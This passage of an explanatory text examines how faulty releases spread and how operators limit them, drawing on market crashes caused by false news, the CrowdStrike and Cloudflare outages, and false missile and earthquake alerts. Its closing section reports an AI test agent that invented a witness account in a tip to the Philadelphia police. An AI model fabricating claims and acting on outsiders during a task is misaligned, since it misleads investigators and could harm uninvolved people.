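Every check described so far lets some errors through, and the harm they do depends on how many people and programs act on them before somebody steps in. On 8 September 2008, investors who had seen a six-year-old article about United Airlines' bankruptcy sold the company's shares, driving the price down by three quarters. The price hit its low before Bloomberg's news terminals carried the headline.

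### An old bankruptcy story, minute by minute

On 10 December 2002, the Chicago Tribune reported that United's parent company had filed for bankruptcy. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) uses press reports to reconstruct how the article later resurfaced.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Person or software |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 7 September | The article appears among the most viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper | Probably software |
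| Soon afterwards | Google News finds the page and adds it to its index | Software |
| Monday morning | An employee of a financial information firm finds it while searching for recent bankruptcies | Person |
| 10:53 | The employee sends a summary and a link to Bloomberg's service for professionals | Person |
| 10:57 to 11:00 | The shares, at $11.85 when the summary went out, plunge to $3.00 | Unclear |
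| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News terminals | Unclear |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading, with the price back at about $8 | Unclear |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Probably people |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg posts a correction | Probably people |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes near $11.25 | Unclear |

The page apparently had no date. *Bankruptcy Rumor Sparks United Airlines Sell-Off* (Schaper, 2008) reports that the information firm insisted Google had dated the story 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman said the content was clearly about 2002. Both could be right, because a program that finds no date on a page may use the day it found the page.

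The employee could have caught the error but passed it on. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, while the shares were trading at around $12 that morning. A program can compare those two prices in a fraction of a second.

The sellers between 10:57 and 11:00 were probably acting on the summary or the article, since the headline came later. It is unclear how many of them were programs. Buyers had already brought the price more than halfway back when trading was halted, nine minutes before United issued its denial.

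### A week of lower prices

To find out how long the effect lasted, Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the shares would have been worth without the false story. They fitted an equation to prices from March to 5 September 2008, in steps of 15 minutes:

United's return = constant + *a* × market return + *b* × airline return + *c* × oil return + error

Each return is the amount above a risk-free interest rate. The market return comes from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the airline return comes from a world index of airline shares. The equation explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns. The researchers then put in the actual market, airline and oil returns after 8 September to predict United's share price at each moment.

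The prediction error had a standard deviation of about 1.3% per step. Independent errors accumulate with the square root of the number of steps, and three trading days contain 78 steps, so two standard deviations come to 2 × 1.3% × √78, or about 23%. Because these are logarithmic returns, a fall of that size puts the price about 20% below the prediction. United's shares were still below this level at the close on 10 September. They came back within one standard deviation on 15 September and matched the prediction on 16 September, the seventh trading day counting the 8th. For about a week after that, they stayed within 0.3% of it on average.

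In *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?*, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011) tested three explanations for the delay: that the shares had become harder to trade, that investors had come to distrust news about United, and that the banking crisis was to blame (Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September). None fitted the data well, so they left the question unanswered.

The method can't separate the effect of the false story from that of other news about United that week, so part of the delay could be coincidence. That is somewhat less likely because shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell by 26% to 32% in the same minutes as United's, closed 2.5% to 5.3% down, and took about as long to recover. But news affecting all US airlines could have slowed the recovery of all five.

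At the lowest prices, the five companies had lost about $3.5 billion in market value, two thirds of it in airlines that the story wasn't about. Most of that loss was never realized, because the prices recovered. People who sold near the bottom lost money permanently, and their buyers gained the same amount. The slow recovery also hurt people who sold later. Someone who sold United shares on the afternoon of 10 September, two days after the correction, got roughly 20% less than the model predicted.

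### How trading programs read the news

On 23 April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 143 points, or 1%, in about two minutes. It had recovered fully by 1:18 p.m., ten minutes after the tweet, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. KQED says the tweet was posted at 1:07 p.m., not 1:08, and cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion.

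Many trading firms buy news that programs can read. Dawn describes a service from Thomson Reuters that scanned 50,000 news sources, marked who had done what, where, when and why, and sent this information to clients as code in less than a thousandth of a second. The client's program then gave each word a value, ranked the outlet, and decided whether to trade.

Irene Aldridge, a consultant on such programs, said many of them simply counted positive and negative words. The false tweet would score −2 on such a count, for "explosions" and "injured", and so would a denial saying there had been no explosions and nobody was injured. A language model would distinguish the denial from the false report, but it could not detect from the tweet's words that a hacker had written them.

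Experts disagreed about whether trading programs had read the tweet. Some thought that human traders had paused when they saw it, and that programs had sold because buyers were disappearing. If so, more careful news filtering would have only partly protected these programs, which were also reacting to prices that other people's mistakes had moved.

Trading programs could have checked the false report against the Associated Press's own news wire. It never appeared there, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so a program that waited for the wire would not have sold. Adam Sussman, a market researcher quoted by Dawn, said professional investors would look for the same news from Bloomberg or Thomson Reuters before selling. That check would have worked in 2013, when no major outlet repeated the claim as fact, but it would have failed in 2025.

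### Repetition that looks like confirmation

At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April 2025, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to US President Donald Trump, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Hassett answered that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide". Less than two hours later, a circulating headline said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

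Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, traced how the tariff-pause claim spread. Share prices began to climb at 10:09. The earliest known post, at 10:11, came from an X account with about 700 followers. At 10:13 an anonymous account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, passed the claim to its 850,000 followers. The business channel CNBC mentioned it on air at about 10:14 and soon put it in a caption, and Reuters then ran a story crediting CNBC. At 10:33 a CNBC reporter said the White House had called it "fake news".

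The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. NDTV's *This Is Madness* (2025) puts the gain at over $2.5 trillion in seven minutes.

By then, an investor looking for a second source could have found several, but they relied on one another. The news service Benzinga had also carried the headline, and later blamed X, according to 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs*. When asked for a source, the Walter Bloomberg account named Reuters, which had relied on CNBC. Axios reports that CNBC had brought up the claim to explain why prices were jumping. The person behind Walter Bloomberg told the Wall Street Journal that they had trusted the headline partly "given the market movement", but prices were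 rising because people believed the headline.

This is the same mistake as counting seismic stations that share a communications link as independent. Software can avoid it by tracing each report back through the sources it names and counting only the original ones. Here the reports cited each other in a circle, so the count would have been zero. Comparing the headline with a transcript of Hassett's interview would also have exposed the error. A plausibility check probably would not have, since two days later Trump did announce a 90-day delay to some tariffs for every country except China.

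The headline's source remains unknown. The owner of the smaller account said that trading desks had been sending it around since 10:09, and GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) reports that traders on the New York Stock Exchange floor were cheering about a minute before the Walter Bloomberg post. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the two accounts for the whole rally.

### Rate, audience and time

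A rough estimate of the harm from a fault needs only a few numbers. Suppose a pipeline makes *r* faulty releases a minute, each reaches *A* people or machines, and *T* minutes pass before the operator stops them. The number of times someone receives a faulty output is *r* × *A* × *T*. Multiplying by the average harm *c* from each gives

harm = *c* × *r* × *A* × *T*

For a single article that stays online, *r* × *A* is the number of people who read it each minute. In a market, *r* is the number of trades made each minute at the false price.

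The harm from an error depends on how fast the system repeats it, how long it lasts and how many people it reaches. Knight Capital's router ran for 45 minutes at a very high rate, while Japan's false magnitude 9.9 warning was a single message that stood for eight minutes but sounded on millions of phones. Because these factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm, so an operator can start with whichever is easiest to reduce.

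The table shows the effect of applying one safeguard at a time to a hypothetical pipeline that sends out two faulty releases a minute, each to 50,000 people, for 30 minutes.

| Brake | Term it reduces | Faulty outputs received |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 million |
| Release to 1% of the audience until the fault appears | *A*, from 50,000 to 500 | 30,000 |
| Hold each item for 20 minutes while someone checks it | *T*, from 30 minutes to 10 | 1 million |
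| Halt automatically after 3 minutes of unusual activity | *r*, from 2 a minute to an average of 0.2 | 300,000 |

The estimate is crude because the harm varies from one output to the next. The first false headline, for example, moves prices more than the tenth. *T* also includes the time to detect the fault and the time it then takes to stop it, and stopping it can take much longer than detecting it.

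### Releasing to a small group first

On 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers new rules for detecting attacks, and the rules made Windows crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

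CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The new rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program on the customer's computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. The software that checked rules before release missed the problem because it was also written for 21 pieces of information.

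CrowdStrike released the detection rules at 04:09 Coordinated Universal Time and withdrew them 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to detection rules, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code.

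If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to 1% of the 8.5 million devices that crashed and watched for ten minutes, it would probably have crashed at most 85,000. The fault was easy to notice because computers crashed the next time the program applied the new rule, and a crashed computer stops reporting to CrowdStrike. The company now sends new rules to a small test group first, then to successively larger groups, waiting after each, and lets customers choose when they receive them.

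Delaying the July update by an hour or two to release it in stages would have done very little harm, because the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The usual argument against stages, that attackers move fast and customers need new rules at once, is a good one for rules that block an attack already under way.

Sixteen months later Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects the traffic of many websites, had a similar failure. Its bot-detection software reads a file listing the features that a model uses to tell bots from people. The file is rebuilt every five minutes and sent to every machine in the network. On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it past a limit of 200 features and crashed the software that routes traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

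An automated test detected the failure at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline, though the same post also gives 11:20 as the start. Engineers were confident by 13:37 that the file was the cause, and they stopped distributing it at 14:24. Finding the cause took about two hours of *T* and the repair took another 47 minutes, while bad files kept going out to the whole network.

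Cloudflare had been introducing the database change gradually, but this did not protect anyone, because each file built from the database still went to the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. A rebuild produced a bad file only if it ran on a part of the database that already had the change, so the network kept failing and recovering. That looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down as well.

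Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare released software in stages but sent configuration everywhere within seconds. It did so again on 5 December to protect customers quickly from a newly discovered vulnerability, and 28% of the applications behind its network failed for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concedes that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

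According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), by May 2026 the company was releasing most configuration changes in stages and automatically reversing them if something went wrong. Software that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the previous one. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is the company's own prediction, but it is believable because either change alone would probably have limited the fault that much.

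Monitoring has to detect wrong output as well as crashes, though. Some Cloudflare customers were on an older version of the routing software, which didn't crash when it received the bad file. Instead, it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites set to block bots would have turned away many real people. Engineers who monitored a staged release only for crashes would have seen no reason to stop sending the file to those customers.

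Errors in text are even harder to catch, because a wrong sentence doesn't crash anything and the operator may depend on readers to report it. Suppose one in 2,000 readers who see a false figure tells the publisher. On average, 2,000 people will read it before the first report, however small the first stage of the release is. If the story reaches 10,000 readers a minute and the publisher takes ten minutes to remove it, another 100,000 will see it. Releasing the story to only 1% of readers at first cuts that 100,000 to 1,000, so the total drops from about 102,000 to 3,000.

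But at that lower rate, the first report takes 20 minutes to arrive instead of 12 seconds. If the first stage lasted only five minutes, 500 people would read the story and there would be a 78% chance that nobody reported it. If nobody did, the publisher would release it to everyone with more confidence than before. A stage should therefore last long enough to produce several reports if something is wrong.

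Releasing news to a small group first works badly when that group can pass it on. The first known post of the tariff claim came from an account with about 700 followers (800 according to Euronews (2025)), and the claim was on television within minutes. Staged release of market news would also let the first group trade before everyone else. Earthquake warnings can't be released in stages because there isn't time.

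### Holding items that could do great harm

A publisher can instead hold the few items that could do the most damage, such as a report that a company has gone bankrupt. This reduces *T* because some of the time it takes to detect an error passes before the release.

A hold limits the spread of an error only if somebody uses the time to check. United issued its denial at least partly because its share price had collapsed. If Bloomberg's service had held the summary for 20 minutes and then released it unchanged, the collapse would probably have come 20 minutes later. During the hold, someone has to ask the company, look for the court filing or find the date of the original article. For United, any of these checks would probably have taken less than the 23 minutes between the summary and the reported denial.

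Competition discourages holds, because a news service that waits five minutes on a true story loses readers to one that doesn't, and a trading firm that waits sells at a worse price. On 7 April 2025, a hold at one outlet would have removed one apparent confirmation of the claim, but it would not have prevented the rally, which began before any major outlet repeated it.

Labeling an item as unconfirmed is a useful compromise between holding it and publishing it as fact. Bloomberg News never published the tariff headline, but told listeners to its audio service that unconfirmed social media reports of a delay had pushed the market up, according to NDTV. A feed read by programs should put the "unconfirmed" label in its own field, because a program that counts words may ignore it in a sentence.

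### Pausing a market automatically

A market halt makes all traders on an exchange wait at the same time, so none of them gains by refusing to wait. A halt can also work before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

The best-known example, on 6 May 2010, lasted five seconds. US share prices were falling fast, and so were the main S&P 500 futures, contracts that traders use to bet on the index or insure against a fall. Some holders had placed stop orders, instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next order, much like two repricing programs that undercut each other.

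*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes the last second before the pause. Sales took the price down to 1,062 points, which triggered a stop order. That order pushed the price to 1,060.25 and triggered others, which pushed it to 1,059. Another stop order at 1,059 took it to 1,056. The exchange's software was set to pause trading if stop orders would move the price by more than six points, about half a percent. For five seconds it matched no trades, but people could still enter, change and cancel orders. Trading reopened at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

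Duffy chaired CME Group, which ran the exchange, so he had an interest in showing that the pause had worked. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports a similar account from US regulators, in which selling pressure eased and buyers returned after the pause. The price might have turned without the pause. The shares of individual companies offer a rough comparison, because no pause covered them on every exchange. Some kept falling for minutes after the futures began to recover, but they were also less heavily traded, which could explain part of the difference.

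The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of those shares. Duffy believed that orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers and no comparable protection. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent about two minutes after the futures had reopened. A halt on one exchange can therefore make prices worse if traders can go to another. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses across all markets.

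A five-second pause can interrupt a chain of stop orders, because buyers need only time to place their orders, but it is too short to correct a false report. An official advisory committee said the 2010 pause had worked well but might not be long enough after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. When the false tariff claim spread in a later incident, the White House's denial reached CNBC's viewers 22 minutes after the first known post, so a five-second pause would have ended while traders still believed the claim.

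Nasdaq's halt in United's shares lasted 83 minutes, long enough for the denial and the correction to spread. But it began seven minutes after the price hit its low, so it didn't protect the people who had sold at $3. To protect them, the exchange would have needed an automatic halt, triggered by, say, a 20% fall within five minutes. Real disasters would trigger it too, and shareholders would then have to wait to sell. That delay is easier to justify for one company's shares than for a whole market.

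Triggers also miss moves they were not designed for. In May 2010 the Dow fell by just under 10%, but a market-wide halt at that time of day required a 20% fall. The 2013 tweet moved the index by only 1%, which is common on an ordinary day. The US market-wide halt applies only to falls, so it could not have interrupted the tariff rally, in which the people hurt were buyers.

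## Stopping the system and correcting the record

On the morning of 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. Its staff knew within about a minute that the warning was false, because it arrived on their own phones. They took more than half an hour to send a correction through the same system, and spent most of that time on work they could have done months earlier.

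An operator has five things to do after a faulty release, and the order matters. Knight Capital's staff tried to repair their router before disconnecting it, which spread the fault to seven more servers.

| Step | Who needs the authority | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Anyone on duty | A way for staff to receive their own releases, and a phone number for outsiders |
| Stop further releases | Any one person on duty, without approval | One tested command, and a fallback for anything that must keep running |
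| Find out what went out, and to whom | The person running the response | A log of each release with its text, time, channel and audience |
| Correct it through the same channels | A named person on each shift, and a deputy | Finished messages, and logins that work |
| Restart | Someone who is not under pressure to get the system back | The input that caused the failure, saved so that staff can run it again |

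### Where Hawaii's 38 minutes went

The alert began as a drill. A night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording that included both "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE" and "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". One officer, who later said he had believed the attack was real, chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" on the confirmation prompt.

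The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasters and phone companies, published a timeline in the FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018). It divides the delay like this:

| Time | Minutes | What the staff were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:12 | 5 | Telling officials that the alert was false, then cancelling it |
| 8:12 to 8:27 | 15 | Phoning, posting on social media, and choosing a type of message for the correction |
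| 8:27 to 8:31 | 4 | Checking that choice with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| 8:31 to 8:45 | 14 | Logging in, writing the correction and sending it |

The cancellation kept the alert from reaching phones that had been off or out of range, but it sent nothing to people who already had the alert. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, puts the cancellation at 8:13 and explains part of the delay. A colleague told the officer who had sent the alert to cancel it, but the officer just sat there, and another colleague took over the mouse. An officer who thinks a missile is coming has a good reason not to cancel the warning, so an operator can't rely on the person who made the mistake to undo it.

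The call to FEMA was unnecessary, because Hawaii's agency had the authority to send the correction itself and wrongly believed it had to consult first. But the call accounted for only about four of the 38 minutes. Writing and sending the correction took much longer, although the version for phones was 14 words. By 8:10 the agency had confirmed with Pacific Command that there was no launch. If it had had a message already written and a clear rule about who could send it, it could have sent the correction at about that time.

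Some of the agency's planners had already identified the need for an "all clear" message in the missile checklist, and Oliveira concluded that the delay would not have happened if the agency had written the procedure in the previous two months. Staff had practised the checklist 26 times, but the drill on 13 January covered only the first seven of its 20 steps. The steps for ending an alert came last, and they didn't include a message to the public. The agency added an "all clear" option to its menu on 24 January.

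Other agencies did not necessarily learn from this. In 2020 the Canadian province of Ontario sent millions of people a false alert about a nuclear power plant and took 108 minutes to send a correction, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro.

### Two people to send, one to stop

Hawaii's agency afterwards required two people to approve every test and live alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told the US Senate on behalf of the FCC that a second person's approval would have prevented the false alert, since only one officer had misunderstood the drill. That seems right. Oliveira recommended enforcing the rule with a supervisor's password, which is also reasonable for sending an alert.

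The same rule would be a mistake for the cancel command. The day supervisor was not in the room during the drill, so a cancellation that needed a supervisor's password would have taken even longer. One person should be able to stop a release because a wrong stop is usually easy to reverse. But a false all-clear during a real attack could bring people out of shelter, so whoever sends one should first confirm with the original source, as the agency had done by 8:10.

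When downstream users forward everything automatically, only the sender can stop an error. Most broadcasters' equipment passed on the Hawaii alert within seconds, as did the four national phone companies, and McGinnis explained that the system gives them no discretion to question an alert.

Officials with the authority to issue a correction also need access to the channels for sending it. Hawaii's governor learned early that the alert was false but could not post this on Twitter until 8:24 because he had forgotten his password, Courthouse News reports. The agency's phone lines became congested at about 8:13. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, recommended backup lines and a procedure for notifying the media. That procedure could have saved a lot of time in Hawaii. The state's defence department called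 the broadcaster Hawaii News Now at 8:18, and by 8:19 the station's app had sent a correction to its users' phones, 26 minutes before the official one.

### Correcting the error where people saw it

Three days after the Hawaii alert, the Japanese public broadcaster NHK told users of its app and website that North Korea appeared to have launched a missile and that they should take cover. Bloomberg News' *Japan broadcaster joins Hawaii in issuing false missile alert* (2018) reports that the alert went out at 6:55 p.m. and the correction at 7:00 p.m. DW's *Japan public TV sends false missile alert* (2018) reports a gap of about ten minutes, and NHK said "a few minutes".

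NHK could correct its error more easily than Hawaii could. It had sent the wrong item through its own internet news equipment, according to its reply in iMediaEthics' *Japanese public broadcaster NHK tweets fake North Korean Missile alert* (2018), so it could use that equipment again without asking another agency. It was also used to publishing several items an hour, while Hawaii's staff had never had to withdraw a missile alert. The Associated Press' *Japan public TV sends mistaken North Korean missile alert* (2018) reports that NHK both deleted its tweet and issued a correction. Deletion protects people who have not yet seen the error but, like Hawaii's cancellation, does not inform those who have.

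The FCC recommends sending a correction over every system that carried the false alert. A post on another channel reaches a different and usually smaller audience. Hawaii's agency tweeted at 8:20 that there was no missile, but Oliveira notes that the tweet went only to its followers. People may also doubt a tweet that contradicts an official alert on their phone, especially when the alert ends with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL".

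The wording of a correction also needs care. In January 2025, Los Angeles County had to tell almost everyone to ignore the Kenneth Fire warning without persuading people near that fire to stay, or people near the Palisades and Eaton fires to ignore their own warnings. "Please disregard the last message" would have been dangerous. The county's follow-up message said that the warning did not apply outside the immediate area of the Kenneth Fire. But its press statement that day, *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), called the original message an evacuation order in one sentence and a warning in the next, although an order tells people to leave and a warning tells them to get ready. A text written in advance would probably have avoided this.

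Japan's cancellation of its magnitude 9.9 alert in October 2026 was clearer in that it gave the time of the warning it withdrew, so nobody could think it referred to another. It also sounded an alarm on many phones, which surprised people. Akiyama reports that the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) attributed this to a design decision from more than 20 years ago and had no plans to change it. Someone sheltering under a table could easily miss a silent notice, but the same alarm could make people think a second earthquake was coming. A separate, gentler sound would avoid both problems, provided people had already heard it in a drill.

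### How many people a correction reaches

Official reviews cover when corrections went out in much more detail than who received them. Oliveira's inquiry gives the times of the Hawaii messages to the minute, but not how many people saw each one or what they believed afterwards. In *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, Fowlkes (2018) told Congress that the false alarm had damaged the credibility of alerts, but cited no measurement.

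In Japan, the prime minister's office repeated the magnitude 9.9 alert on X in a thread of seven posts, and its account was still displaying the error after the JMA had corrected it. When Akiyama checked at about 1:25 p.m., 37 minutes after the JMA cancelled the warning, the first post had about 4.69 million views and 5,900 reposts, and he could find no cancellation on the account. The view count doesn't show how many people remained misinformed, because one person can view a post more than once and many viewers will have received the cancellation on their phones.

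Even people who receive a correction may not go back to acting as they did before. That may be part of why United Airlines' shares took about a week to recover from the false bankruptcy story.

An operator can use a survey to find out how many people saw the correction and believed it. Suppose it phones 400 randomly chosen people in the affected area the next day. Of these, 320 saw the false alert, and 240 of the 320 saw the correction, but 24 of the 240 still think the danger was real. The correction therefore failed for 104 people, or about a third of those who saw the false alert. The operator needs another channel to reach the 80 who missed the correction and a clearer message for the 24 who saw it but didn't believe it. The survey should take place within a day or two, because people soon forget which message they saw first.

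### When stopping does harm

Los Angeles County could not simply turn off its alerts after the Kenneth Fire error, because several of the fires it had been sending alerts for were still burning. The McChrystal Group's *Los Angeles Windstorm and Fire Event Alert and Evacuations After Action Review* counts 209 evacuation notifications for the two largest fires. People who receive no warning assume they are safe, so shutting a warning system down can do more harm than occasionally warning the wrong people.

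From 10 January the county instead sent its phone alerts through the state's warning centre. The county chose the area and drafted the text of each alert, and the centre sent it with different software once the county had confirmed the details. This worked because the state could already send alerts in every Californian county. The extra conversation must have taken some time, but a short delay is usually acceptable for a wildfire warning.

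A good fallback turns off the faulty function and as little else as possible. These are plausible choices for five kinds of system:

| System | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation alerts | Messages from the faulty software | Messages sent through another agency |
| Earthquake warnings | The faulty prediction method | Warnings from a second method |
| Trading | New orders | Cancellation of open orders |
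| Crypto lending | New loans and forced sales | Repayments and extra collateral |
| Automated news | Publication | Drafts for an editor |

An automatic rule that halts releases after five alerts in an hour would suit a small newsroom, but in a warning system it would stop alerts during a series of strong aftershocks or a fast-moving fire. A warning system is safer if it blocks only messages with a specific defect, such as a missing target area, and sends the rest.

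Users should also be able to see when a system has switched to its fallback. If a feed sends a short "still working" signal every minute, a downstream user can tell a broken feed from a quiet day and switch to another source.

### Restarting without a known cause

Los Angeles County went back to its own software on 30 January, after its supplier, Genasys, had added a warning prompt and run tests. But nobody had managed to reproduce the error. If the software lost the target area in one alert out of 50, it would still have a 36% chance of passing 50 tests in a row. It would take about 150 successful tests to be reasonably sure that the fault was gone. When the cause is unknown, the operator needs a control that blocks the harmful result whatever produced it. Here, the control would refuse any message that reaches the federal system without an outline of the target area, unless someone has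 confirmed that the message is for the whole county.

The outside review that the county commissioned from the consultants McChrystal Group might have found out more, but it left out the mistaken alert. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that one official said the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires, while the county formally answered that Congressman Robert Garcia's report had already dealt with the incident. But that report had suggested that the McChrystal review look further into Genasys' explanation.

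The JMA could run a much stronger test in October 2026 because it had the data from the earthquake that had caused its software's error. The agency was probably right to leave the warnings on until it finished the repairs a month later, given how often damaging earthquakes strike Japan.

The agency also had a milder failure that June. Waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines led the software to report a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Japan, where nobody felt anything. The software predicted shaking too weak for a public warning. In a notice that day, the JMA said it would study better ways to recognise distant earthquakes. It is unclear whether that study could have caught the October faults in time, but a near miss like this is a chance, before a false warning reaches the public, to test how the system handles other distant earthquakes, including much larger ones.

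### Copies that outlive the correction

For several days after the Kenneth Fire error, phones in Los Angeles County kept receiving old alerts. Both Genasys' software and an independent tracking service showed no active alerts. Some of the repeats had come from other agencies. County officials texted one another pictures of the messages to work out what was happening. Three days into the emergency, they wrote to a general FCC mailbox for help, according to documents described by Good Morning America. An operator should know beforehand whom to call at each organisation that carries its messages.

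The explanation changed twice. CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles* reports that the county first suspected fire damage to phone masts. In April the county wrote that network equipment had probably stored the messages and sent them when the power came back. In May the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia ruled out downed masts and blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers.

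The last two causes are in the message itself, so its sender or the designers of the format can address them. If every copy of an alert carries the same identifier, a phone can detect a repeat and ignore it. If the alert expires after an hour, equipment that restarts the next day will discard it. With such a short duration, someone whose phone was off for two hours would miss a real warning, but the sender can reduce that risk by renewing the alert under the same identifier while the danger lasts. Los Angeles County also began putting the date and time in the text, so that people can recognise an old alert if their phone still displays it.

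A retraction that programs can act on needs similar information. This invented one withdraws a false earthquake notice:

| Field | Value | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item withdrawn | quake-48213, all versions | Programs can't tell which item is false |
| Status | Withdrawn | Programs may treat the message as a new earthquake or a revised magnitude |
| Time of withdrawal | 2026-12-01 17:42 UTC | Programs can't tell which message is the latest |
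| Correct information | No earthquake occurred | Editors don't know what to write instead |
| Retraction's own identifier | retract-907 | Nobody can undo a mistaken retraction |

The Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for public warnings, has a "cancel" message that lists the alerts it withdraws. To apply it correctly, the receiving program has to store the identifier of each item it uses and keep a list of withdrawn identifiers. Otherwise, a copy that arrives after the retraction will look new, much like the repeats in Los Angeles.

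Retractions also get lost as organisations pass them on. If retractions must pass through four organisations and each forwards 90% of those it receives, only about 66% reach the end of the chain. The original notices are more likely to get through because these systems are built to pass on new items. A publisher can avoid depending on the chain by rechecking the source, say every ten minutes for the first day, and marking its own story as soon as it finds that the source has withdrawn the item.

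AI summaries make it harder to correct a story because they usually carry no identifier from the original. A program that writes summaries should save the identifiers and addresses of its sources with each one, and delete the summary if a source is withdrawn. Before showing a stored summary again, the program should check whether the source pages have changed since it read them. These steps don't help if a model was trained on a false story, which it may repeat unless it also reads the corrected page.

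A publisher should keep a withdrawn story's web address working and put the correction at the top of the page, both as text and in a field that programs can read. A reader or program that followed the links in the Sacramento Bee's false earthquake stories would have found only an error message, which could just as easily have meant that the US Geological Survey's website was broken.

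## What has happened when AI agents acted in public

Given bad data, the worst Quakebot could do was write a false earthquake story. An AI agent picks its own actions, so its operator can't list in advance everything it might release or everyone who might receive it. In July 2026 an agent in a test made up a tip about an unsolved homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police. The company running the test noticed 72 days later.

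### What agents can do between approvals

OpenAI launched personal agents called dots on 29 September 2026. Each dot works around the clock on its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI says dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) adds that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

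Dots also start work without being asked. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through Wallet, ChatGPT's payment feature, also need the user's approval. Dots can now also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords.

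Such approval covers only the step the user sees. A dot that misread the shop's policy would still present a tidy refund request, and the user would be in the same position as the radiologists who saw a suggested rating before making their own. Other steps affect outsiders but don't look like decisions. OpenAI also describes a dot helping to rearrange shifts at a volunteer event, which would normally mean writing to the volunteers. A prompt before every payment is easy to add, but it wouldn't catch a message that gives ten volunteers the wrong time, because sending the message involves no payment.

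Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The agent that sent the false tip ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic had given it the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). One of those pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police.

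At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model submitted a message that began "I may have information regarding this case." In it, the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. But the website had no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty.

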